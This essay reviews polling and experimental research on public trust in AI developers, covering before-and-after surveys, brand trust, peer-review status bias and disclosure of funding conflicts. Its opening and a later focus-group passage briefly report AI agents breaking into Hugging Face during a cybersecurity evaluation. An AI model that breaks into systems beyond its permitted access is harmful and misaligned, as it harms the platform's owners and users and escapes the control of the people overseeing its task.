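In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an investigation in August. To see whether the break-in reduced trust in AI companies, a pollster would ideally have asked the same question about trust in June and again in August.

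The available comparisons are less direct. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave no earlier figure for its question about company leaders, and Pew's latest figure on companies is from February. Two academic projects have repeated questions on related attitudes. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares a survey of 4,767 people in November 2024 with one of 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, when the incident was recent or still under way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of about 1,300 adults, taken in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19.

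| Attitude | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
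| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest | Rutgers University | about 46% (late 2024) | 46% (July 2026) |
| Anger about AI | Rutgers University | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July 2026) |
| Expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Opposition to new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

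Anger and opposition to data centres rose sharply, but measures closer to trust moved much less, and nothing in the table suggests that confidence collapsed in July. These results don't rule out an effect from the incident, because many of the Rutgers and Annenberg interviews probably took place before most people had heard of it, and neither question was about developers.

Later polls don't show a collapse in trust either. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which the pollster called little changed since March. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the March poll reached 1,397 adults by phone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about the same size, a real change of up to about five points could have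 gone unnoticed. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October AP-NORC poll. Pew had found 63% in February. These two figures come from different pollsters and measure concern about the pace of development, which people can worry about without thinking that companies lie.

Overall trust can stay steady while Democrats and Republicans move sharply in opposite directions. In Pew's 2024 survey, the two groups had about the same level of confidence in AI companies. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them, yet the national figure was still 59%. Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to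 56%.

The most likely explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, since people tend to trust institutions more when their own party is in power. For example, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose by 20 points, to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. An incident could therefore reduce trust among one group while politics increases it among another.

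In Gallup's survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell four points nationally but ten points among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%. The share of that age group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes a case in which a scandal was not the main cause of the low trust measured after it. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov between June 6 and 14, 2018. Two months earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

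Each person rated how much confidence they had in five organisations, picked at random from a list of 15, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in "tech companies". Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all.

But Zhang and Dafoe had also run a pilot survey on July 13 and 14, 2017, about eight months before the scandal became major news. Respondents already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in the other organisations, so the scandal can't explain the whole gap. It may have widened the gap, but we can't tell from the two surveys by how much, because the pilot recruited people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks whose users are not a representative sample of Americans.

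The 44% from 2018 and Pew's 33% from 2026 are weak evidence that trust in the industry has fallen, because the answer options were different and "tech companies" in 2018 would have made people think of Google or Apple more than of a specialist AI developer. The ranking of companies and government may be a slightly better guide. In 2018, 41% had confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's interest and 26% had confidence in the federal government. In Anthropic's survey, which also had people rate both at the same job, the government was ahead by 20% to 15%. This suggests that companies have lost their advantage, although the change in wording could account for some of the difference.

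People can distrust AI developers without opposing AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that people's trust in companies did not predict whether they supported developing the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which uses a 2023 US survey, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. The results may conflict, or public opinion may have changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People can also favour a technology while wanting firm limits on the companies that build it.

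### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. One reason he gave is that bad events are more noticeable, because an accident happens on a particular day while years of careful maintenance produce no news. People also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. He added that distrust tends to last, because people avoid an organisation they distrust and interpret its later actions as negatively as they can.

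Slovic tested the idea by asking 103 college students how much each of 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad events generally had much stronger effects than the good ones. The exception was the creation of a local advisory board with legal power to close the plant, which substantially increased trust.

This evidence is limited because the students were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly, and because the good and bad events weren't equally important. A serious accident at a plant matters much more than an inspection that goes well.

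Later work suggests that the effect depends on what people already think. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Cvetkovich and colleagues as finding that people who trust an industry tend to judge information about its companies favourably. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon asked people in Britain about events involving genetically modified food. Bad events again had more effect than good ones on average. But people with firm views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and the asymmetry was clearest among people in the middle.

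If the same is true of AI, an incident would have little effect on the 45% of Americans who already have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. It would most affect people without a settled view, such as the 56% who told Verasight they didn't know enough to say who should judge a model's safety. These people are also the least likely to follow news about AI, so they might never hear of the incident. Many people's opinions of particular AI developers may change more easily than the opinions in these studies, because they are only a few years old, whereas nuclear power and modified food were already long-running public controversies when the research was done.

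Losing trust quickly can be reasonable. In the earlier example, the careful developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and the careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. A catastrophe multiplies the odds that a developer is the careless one by 100, while a quiet year raises the odds that it is the careful one by only about 1%. Someone who updated correctly on this evidence alone would need about 463 quiet years to regain the confidence they lost after one catastrophe.

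The argument is weaker for small, common faults. Suppose a careful developer reports at least one minor incident in half of all years, and a careless one does so in three quarters of them. A year with an incident multiplies the odds that the developer is careless by 1.5, while a year without one doubles the odds that it is careful, so the year without an incident is stronger evidence. People who lose a lot of trust over every minor fault would be overreacting.

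Polls give the asymmetry principle only mixed support. In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses' use of AI improved gradually for two years before falling in 2026. The fall was quicker than the rise, as Slovic would expect, but trust remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

### What before-and-after polls can't separate

Even with two well-timed polls, it would be hard to show that an incident had changed people's minds, because other events between the polls could also affect trust. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from mid-September 2026, followed a week of public warnings about the technology. Quinnipiac's survey later that month also came after warnings about rogue AI agents. If trust had been lower in September than in June, the July incident, the September warnings or something unrelated could have been the cause.

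Opinion was also getting worse before the summer. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, an average rise of about three points a year. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Americans' views of AI as souring. A pollster who found a small decline in trust after July would have to show that it was larger than expected from the existing trend.

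Most polls sample different people each time, so some of the change may come from who happened to answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reduced this problem by interviewing 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points between the full samples (95% interval 6.9 to 16.6) and by 12.5 points among the people interviewed twice (9.0 to 16.1). This is strong evidence that individuals changed their minds, but it doesn't show why. Electricity bills, local campaigns and national news about AI are all plausible reasons. A general turn against AI is a less likely explanation, because the same people's expectations about its overall impact on the country barely changed.

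A survey already under way when an incident becomes public offers a better comparison, because people interviewed just before and just after have lived through almost the same events. Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample between June 16 and 28 and the other half between July 7 and 19. The survey had no question about trust in AI companies, but it illustrates why this method needs a large sample. Each half had about 660 people and a margin of error of about five points, so the difference between them would have to exceed roughly seven points to be distinguishable from chance.

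A vignette experiment in which only some participants read about an incident avoids most of these difficulties, because politics, existing trends and other news affect both groups equally. But reading a paragraph in a survey is a much weaker experience than following a real incident in the news for weeks.

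## Do reputation and status make a developer more believable?

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results for each brand, so it can show whether people trust one developer more than another, which a poll about "AI companies" can't. In March and April 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked US adults how much they trusted each brand to do the right thing. Respondents could also say that they didn't know or had no opinion.

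### Trust in named companies

| Brand | Trust it a lot or some | Trust it not much or not at all | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Character.AI | 21% | 15% | 64% | 58% |
| Perplexity AI | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
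| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| DeepSeek AI | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 45% |

The last column excludes people without an opinion. Rounding could shift its figures by a few points for the lesser-known brands, and xAI's 9% is partly derived by subtracting the other answers from 100%.

In the first column, as many Americans trust Meta AI as trust Gemini, and more than twice as many trust Meta AI as trust Anthropic. Most of Meta AI's lead over Anthropic comes from being better known. Only 32% had no opinion of Meta AI, against 73% for Anthropic, and among people who had an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic and 56% trusted Meta AI. Familiarity doesn't always help, though. By Laughlin's figures, 37% of the Americans who are aware of xAI distrust it, making it the fifth most distrusted of 3,198 brands.

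For any given brand, the share of people with no opinion is about 20 points higher among those who don't use AI. People who have a view of Anthropic are therefore probably keener on AI than most, so it doesn't follow that 65% of Americans would trust the company if they knew it better.

A brand can also mean a product to some people and a company to others. In the US, ChatGPT's net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) was 18 points, while that of its maker, OpenAI, was about 9. ChatGPT's score ranged from 3 in Canada to 80 in Nigeria. OpenAI's safety record is much the same in every country, so most of that range must come from differences in what people have heard, how they use the product and how readily they trust companies.

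A well-known parent company may help a new product. Laughlin thinks Gemini has an advantage in Japan because of Google's standing there, where Google Search is the most trusted brand. In the US, Gemini gained 6 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, more than any other leading AI brand. Meta AI also has a famous parent but lost 5 points, so fame alone can't explain Gemini's rise. Anthropic gained 1.4 points and OpenAI lost 2.2, but changes that small may not mean much.

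### Which traits people reward

Real companies differ in too many ways for a brand poll to show why people trust one more than another, so Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) used invented ones in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. In February 2024, they recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups and had them grade short descriptions of AI companies with no names or histories. Each description covered five traits, each with three possible levels. The table shows how many points each level added to a company's grade, compared with the lowest level of the same trait.

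| Trait | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its technology works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Attention to society | Doesn't envision benefits for society or use customer feedback | Envisions benefits but doesn't use feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | National industry standards: +0.47 | International industry standards: +0.62 |
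| Training data | A limited amount from public sources | A large amount from public sources: +0.43 | A limited amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

Five traits with three levels each make 243 possible companies, too many for one person to grade, so Prissé and colleagues divided them into nine sets of 27. Each participant first graded 13 practice descriptions, which didn't count towards the main results, and then graded one set. Participants gave 16,200 ratings in total across the nine sets.

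The article doesn't state the end points of the rating scale, so it isn't clear whether 1.82 points is a lot. For comparison, the estimated rating is about 2.9 for a company with the lowest level of every trait and about 7.4 for one with the best-liked level of every trait. Full explanations account for about 40% of that difference, attention to society for about a third, and reliability for only 3%.

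In a second task, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. Each company was average except for one trait, which was at its highest or lowest level. When the two companies had different strengths, participants chose the one that gave full explanations 72% of the time, compared with 65% for attention to society and 38% for reliability. When each company had a weakness, they chose the one that gave no explanations 37% of the time and the one that followed its own internal standards 40% of the time.

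The result on standards matters for AI developers because they mostly judge their models against safety frameworks they wrote themselves, which is the lowest level in this experiment. National standards produced about three quarters of the gain that international ones did. Participants seem to have cared mainly that someone outside the company helped write the rules.

Despite the low score for reliability, people may care a great deal about a developer's competence once they have a reason to doubt it. Even at the lowest level of reliability, the company's technology could do its job in standard environments, so nobody graded a company whose product didn't work. The trait also described how many situations the technology could handle, not how often it makes mistakes or whether its maker can measure its dangers.

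A bigger problem with applying the result on transparency is that participants only read a sentence stating that the company "provides full explanations". They never saw an explanation, and the experiment gave them no reason to doubt the sentence. In practice, the claim of transparency often comes from the developer itself, and a careless developer can make it as easily as a careful one. Prissé and colleagues also found that full explanations and attention to society were worth about 0.4 points more together than separately. They took this to mean that people trust a company's words more when its actions support them, but participants only read a description of those actions.

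The companies were invented, so the experiment tests the traits that make up a good reputation but doesn't show what a real company's name adds. None of the descriptions included a broken promise or an accident, for instance, although a reputation is supposed to reflect past conduct. The participants also weren't typical of Singapore's population. A third earned less than $1,000 a month, and the researchers think the sample contained an unusually large share of students. Singaporeans are also far more likely than Americans to trust their government to regulate AI, so Americans might give companies less credit for following a national standard.

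### Does scientific standing help?

Developers employ many scientists and publish a lot of research, so they might benefit from the public's respect for science. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that AI scientists get only part of that respect. In February 2025 they asked 1,716 US adults the same 13 questions about AI scientists and scientists in general, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

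AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 for scientists in general. On trustworthiness they scored 2.97 against 3.56, a gap more than twice as large. They also scored much lower on sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.19) and on avoiding unintended consequences (2.33 against 2.85). The two groups were almost level on preventing fraud, at 3.11 and 3.17, so Americans don't seem to think AI research is especially prone to faked results. Their doubts are more about what AI scientists want and what their work might lead to, and a strong publication record does little to ease those doubts.

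The survey asked about all AI scientists, including university researchers with no connection to a developer. In early 2025, liberals and conservatives were only 0.28 points apart on AI scientists, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general. That gap may have changed, since Democrats and Republicans have moved apart in their confidence in AI companies.

The industry's most famous people may do little to build trust. In Laughlin's report, only 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups on messages about the dangers of AI. The first version of the script referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The second version, which replaced those references with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, was considerably more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard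 of the break-in. Engagious didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and a dramatic real event might persuade people more than any set of names, so this is only a hint that people find events more convincing than famous people.

Experts may judge companies differently because they know more about them. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They rated their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The scores are dated because the survey took place in September and October 2019, before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT.

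OpenAI scored highest among the companies, at 1.50, followed by Microsoft (1.43), DeepMind (1.37) and Google (1.35). With only about 100 to 130 ratings for each company, the order of those four could easily be due to chance. Facebook scored clearly lower, at 0.58. All of the companies scored well below non-governmental scientific organisations (2.12). OpenAI had announced its move away from being a pure nonprofit only six months earlier, and its original status may have raised its score.

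Zhang and colleagues also give comparable scores from the 2018 survey of the American public, who put Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon between 1.19 and 1.26. These scores are so close that people were probably expressing one opinion about big technology companies. The researchers distinguished more between the same four, scoring them from 0.88 to 1.43. Both groups trusted Facebook least of the American companies. The researchers' more detailed opinions weren't necessarily more accurate, because many of them may have had friends or former colleagues at these companies. Only 17% of the researchers invited took part, and the two surveys worded the question slightly differently.

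### Famous names in peer review

The best experiments on status come from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Some journals and conferences show reviewers the authors' names and others hide them, so researchers can test how much a name changes an expert's judgement.

WSDM, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining, tested whether reviewers who knew who had written a paper favoured certain authors over others whose papers were equally good. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes how the organisers sent each of 500 submissions to four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. They used the other two reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality.

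A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, and an author from one of the top 50 computer-science universities multiplied them by 1.58. An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 2.10 (95% interval about 1.3 to 3.4). That would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. Two of the three people who wrote up the experiment worked at Google, and they recommended hiding authors' names, which would have removed their employer's advantage.

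The measure of quality was rough. The scores of two reviewers who couldn't see the names had a correlation of 0.38, which is low for people reading the same paper. If papers from the big companies were better in ways those two reviewers missed, the reviewers who could see the names may have been responding to quality rather than to the names. Reviewers also had some say in which papers they got, and those who could see the names were slightly keener to review papers from top universities and companies. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

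Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, held quality constant by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, 313 reviewers agreed without knowing who had written it, and each then received a copy with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

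Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Among those who saw Smith's name, 59% wanted to accept the paper outright or after minor changes, compared with 10% of those who saw Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions. This last finding matters most for safety claims because it suggests that a famous name can make the evidence look stronger.

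Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone spreads to things the observer knows less about. Few reviewers are likely to have known Smith personally, and they couldn't win his favour because he wouldn't learn who they were. But the study used one paper in one field, and the gap in status between the two authors was about as large as it could be. Their names may also have suggested different nationalities or backgrounds, so being unknown may not explain all of Inoua's disadvantage.

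Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names. Hiding the names made no significant difference for authors at the most or least prestigious institutions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* tested a wider range of disciplines and found weak evidence of such bias. It also cites an earlier experiment in which 899 professors at US schools of public health each rated four abstracts. Professors were more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague when its authors were listed as being from a rich country rather than a poor one, but there was no evidence that this changed how strong they thought the research was.

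According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments on prestige bias in peer review are scarce and can lead to incompatible conclusions. Differences in how much prestige the experiments compare may explain some of the disagreement, since a Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger signal to reviewers than the name of a good university. It seems fairly safe to conclude that very high status can change expert judgements a lot, but the evidence on ordinary prestige is mixed.

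### A fair shortcut or undeserved credit?

Reviewers who favour famous authors may be reasoning sensibly, because famous researchers usually became famous by doing good work, and their next paper is probably better than average. Goldman also counts credentials and track records as evidence a novice can use to judge experts.

*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* offers a way to test whether an author's reputation sways reviewers. If well-known authors succeed only because their papers are better, they should do just as well when reviewers can't see their names. Vernon Smith's paper did much worse without his name on it, so by this test, reviewers were giving it extra credit because he wrote it.

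But the test depends on reviewers being able to tell how good a paper is by reading it, and the low agreement between WSDM's reviewers suggests that they often can't. When someone's own judgement is that unreliable, it may be reasonable to give weight to the author's record. To find out whether names make reviews better or worse, researchers would have to check the reviews against something learned later, such as whether the results replicated. Neither Tomkins and colleagues nor Huber and colleagues did this. Their experiments show that names influence reviewers, but not how often the influence leads to a mistake.

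Even when reputation is a fair guide, relying on it does harm if several people do so one after another. A journal's editor usually knows who wrote a paper and can take that into account. But if the reviewers have already raised their scores because the author is famous, and the editor also gives weight to that fame, it counts twice. The same could happen with a safety claim. Suppose an evaluator gives a prestigious laboratory the benefit of the doubt, a journalist is impressed by both the laboratory and the evaluation, and a customer relies on the journalist. The customer appears to have three sources of reassurance, but each rests partly on the laboratory's prestige.

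Giving undeserved credit to people with status also hurts people without it. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, naming Inoua, who had co-written the paper, raised its rejection rate from 48% to 65%. A small developer that tests its models thoroughly, or an unknown evaluator that finds a fault in a famous company's model, could also struggle to be taken seriously.

Status could have a stronger or weaker effect for AI developers than it does in this research. It could be stronger because peer reviewers are experts who can read the whole paper, while most outsiders have neither the expertise nor the evidence behind a safety claim, so they might depend more on status. It could be weaker because academic fame mostly brings admiration, while some of the best-known AI companies are among the most distrusted. People can admire a company's research without trusting the company. Facebook was one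 of WSDM's four "top companies" in 2017, and two years later machine-learning researchers trusted it less than any other American company on their list. The WSDM figure covers all four companies together, however, so it doesn't show that Facebook's own papers benefited.

Reputation seems to be a fairer guide to some safety claims than to others. A laboratory's scientific standing is reasonable evidence that it ran a difficult test competently. It is much weaker evidence that the laboratory chose the right test, reported unfavorable results or would have delayed a profitable release, because these depend on its honesty and priorities. Americans seem to make a similar distinction, rating AI scientists as fairly competent but not especially trustworthy.

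### The same claim from different developers

Researchers do not appear to have published the most direct test, which would show people one safety claim and vary only the name of the real developer making it. Without that test, nobody can say how much more believable a claim becomes when it comes from Google instead of xAI, or whether the name matters at all once people have read the claim.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closest to testing this. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the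 news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The text's content affected ratings far more than its source did. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges.

This is some evidence against a large effect of status, but it may not apply to developers. Neither source had an obvious stake in the message, whereas a developer has one when it describes its own model. The news outlet was also reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have seen both texts as science.

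In a 2023 study of real companies, cited by Prissé and colleagues, Frank and Otterbring found that consumers who trusted a company more were also more willing to adopt its AI services. That doesn't show that trust made them believe the company's claims, since people might trust a company because they already like its products.

Results from an experiment with real names would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's name would remind many people of ChatGPT, and Meta's would remind them of Facebook, so a difference between the two might have little to do with either company's safety record. Many participants would not have heard of Anthropic, so if its name had no effect, the researchers would need to know whether participants had disregarded the company's reputation or didn't know the company.

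## Does knowing who paid make people doubt a finding?

People often believe a finding less, sometimes much less, when they learn that a company with a conflict of interest had a part in the study. A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that could bias what someone reports. In two trials with doctors, learning about the conflict made no clear difference. These experiments come mostly from health research, where only some readers learned that a food or drug company was involved. None of them involved an AI developer.

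### Adding a company to a research team

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The possible partners were Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, a US government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. Each participant read about one randomly chosen team out of the 15 possible, which ranged from a single partner to all four. They then rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the team would behave, for instance whether it would hide inconvenient findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, changed the topic to the possible benefits of genetically modified grain and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration.

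On average, including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. The Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Purdue raised it by about 0.2 both times, which could be chance, and the government agencies made almost no difference.

| Team | Fairness rating, trans fats | Fairness rating, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
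| Kellogg's and the government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Kellogg's and the Union of Concerned Scientists | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The three without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |

So neither the university nor the public agency reliably offset the harm from Kellogg's involvement. Kellogg's scored higher with all three partners than alone, but in the first experiment that team still scored below every team without Kellogg's. Each rating in the table comes from only 26 to 44 people, so the small differences don't mean much.

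Besley and colleagues asked whether people would act on the results, share them and want the government to pay attention to them, but not how good they thought the science would be. Kellogg's involvement lowered these ratings too, and almost all of the drop was associated with the drop in perceived fairness. This suggests that people discount company research because they expect the company to cheat, though this kind of analysis can't prove it.

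In a third experiment, 222 people gave their views on the trans fats team in their own words. When the team included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% when it didn't. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep the company in check, although some only hoped so.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life, because Besley and colleagues kept only participants who could correctly identify the partners, and many readers never look at funding statements. But they chose Kellogg's partly because people liked it more than similar companies, so a developer that people already distrust might do more harm to a joint project, and a university partner's reputation may not make up for that distrust.

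### Four experiments with clinicians

Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found one of the largest effects. They asked 50 staff at an American hospital, 20 of them physicians, to read about a trial of a fictional antidepressant for children. In one version, the professor presenting the trial had government funding and took no money from industry. In the other, the professor earned about $100,000 a year as a consultant to the drug's maker, and an uncredited medical writer had written the paper.

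Credibility was 11 points lower in the second version, on a scale with a maximum of 35. The study's figure of 31% is this difference as a share of the whole scale, not of the first version's score. None of the ten physicians who read the second version would recommend the drug. The staff marked down the accuracy of the information almost as much as the professor's honesty, although the two versions described the same methods and results.

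In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) found no clear evidence that disclosing industry funding made a trial less credible to 395 Dutch psychiatrists. Each read a one-page summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Some summaries disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that the second author was its consultant, and the rest didn't mention funding. Credibility ratings averaged 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.28 to 0.47, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one as large as Lacasse and Leo's.

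The psychiatrists cared more about the result. They rated the trial 5.10 when the new drug was no better than an existing one, and 4.29 when it was better. This may be because they knew that journals publish too many successful trials. But the new drug also had worse side effects in the unsuccessful version, which may have made that version seem more realistic.

Two other trials are also split. According to NEJM Clinician, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) had 269 internists judge trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying the quality of the methods and the source of funding. The doctors rated trials with better methods more highly. They were also less confident in a trial, and less willing to prescribe the drug, when the funding came from a company rather than the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency.

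In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. Confidence in the conclusions averaged 3.6 out of 10 when the summary didn't mention funding, 3.8 when it named the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' financial ties. None of these differences was statistically significant, but their trial was only big enough to detect a large effect. The data are compatible with a fall of a whole point from naming the funder and listing the ties.

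### Why the doctors reacted differently

I suspect the comparison groups explain a good part of it.

Lacasse and Leo's comparison group read that the professor took no industry money, while the Dutch and French comparison groups read nothing about funding. Tijdink and colleagues point out that the psychiatrists in their study may have assumed a company was behind a trial of a new drug. If so, they learned nothing new from the disclosure. This explanation fits the low confidence in the Dutch and French comparison groups, which was below 5 out of 10 in both trials. By contrast, the version saying the professor took no industry money scored 24 out of 35.

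The conflicts also differed in strength. A research grant is routine, but putting a professor's name on a paper someone else wrote deceives the reader. Lacasse and Leo tested the payments and the ghostwriting together, so their study can't show how much of the effect came from the money. Both declared that they belonged to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion.

Wording and position may matter as well. Lacasse and Leo put the conflict of interest before the medical details, whereas the Dutch and French summaries put the funding at the end, where some readers may have missed it. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that Kesselheim's doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, so they were unlikely to miss the funding. The Dutch and French doctors didn't know what the researchers were testing.

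Credibility ratings differed more between groups of readers than between the disclosed and undisclosed versions of the summary, which were 0.12 points apart. Dutch psychiatrists with research experience rated the summary 0.6 points less credible than their colleagues did, and those who had recently taken drug-company money rated it 1.27 points more credible. The second figure is uncertain because only 14 people were in that group.

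Even experts don't always use disclosures. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) describes a randomised trial covering nearly 1,500 papers submitted to an emergency-medicine journal. Conflict-of-interest statements didn't change reviewers' recommendations, probably because reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use them. Experts do consider more than the text, though, since reviewers elsewhere rated a paper much more favourably because it carried Vernon Smith's name.

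People without expertise may rely more on motives because they can't judge the methods. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found in experiments that alleging a conflict of interest made people less favourable to a scientist's claim, while attacking the scientist's education or carefulness did not. This fits the 1995 model of trust, which treats integrity and ability as separate. But the same article cites a study by Wolters and colleagues in which the quality of the methods mattered much more than the funding, so it isn't settled whether motives or methods matter more.

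Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. Besley and colleagues cite research finding that financial conflicts of interest did not make patients substantially less likely to enrol in clinical trials.

### Should funding lower belief?

Kesselheim and his co-authors were worried by their own result because they believed that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). On this view, if two trials have the same methods, a reader who believes one less because of who paid for it is discarding good evidence.

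The physician who defended the sceptics in NEJM replied that readers can't see all the methods. A company can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, swap the main outcome for one that came out better, or compare its drug with a weak rival. The trial it does publish may still look excellent because it is large, randomised and blinded.

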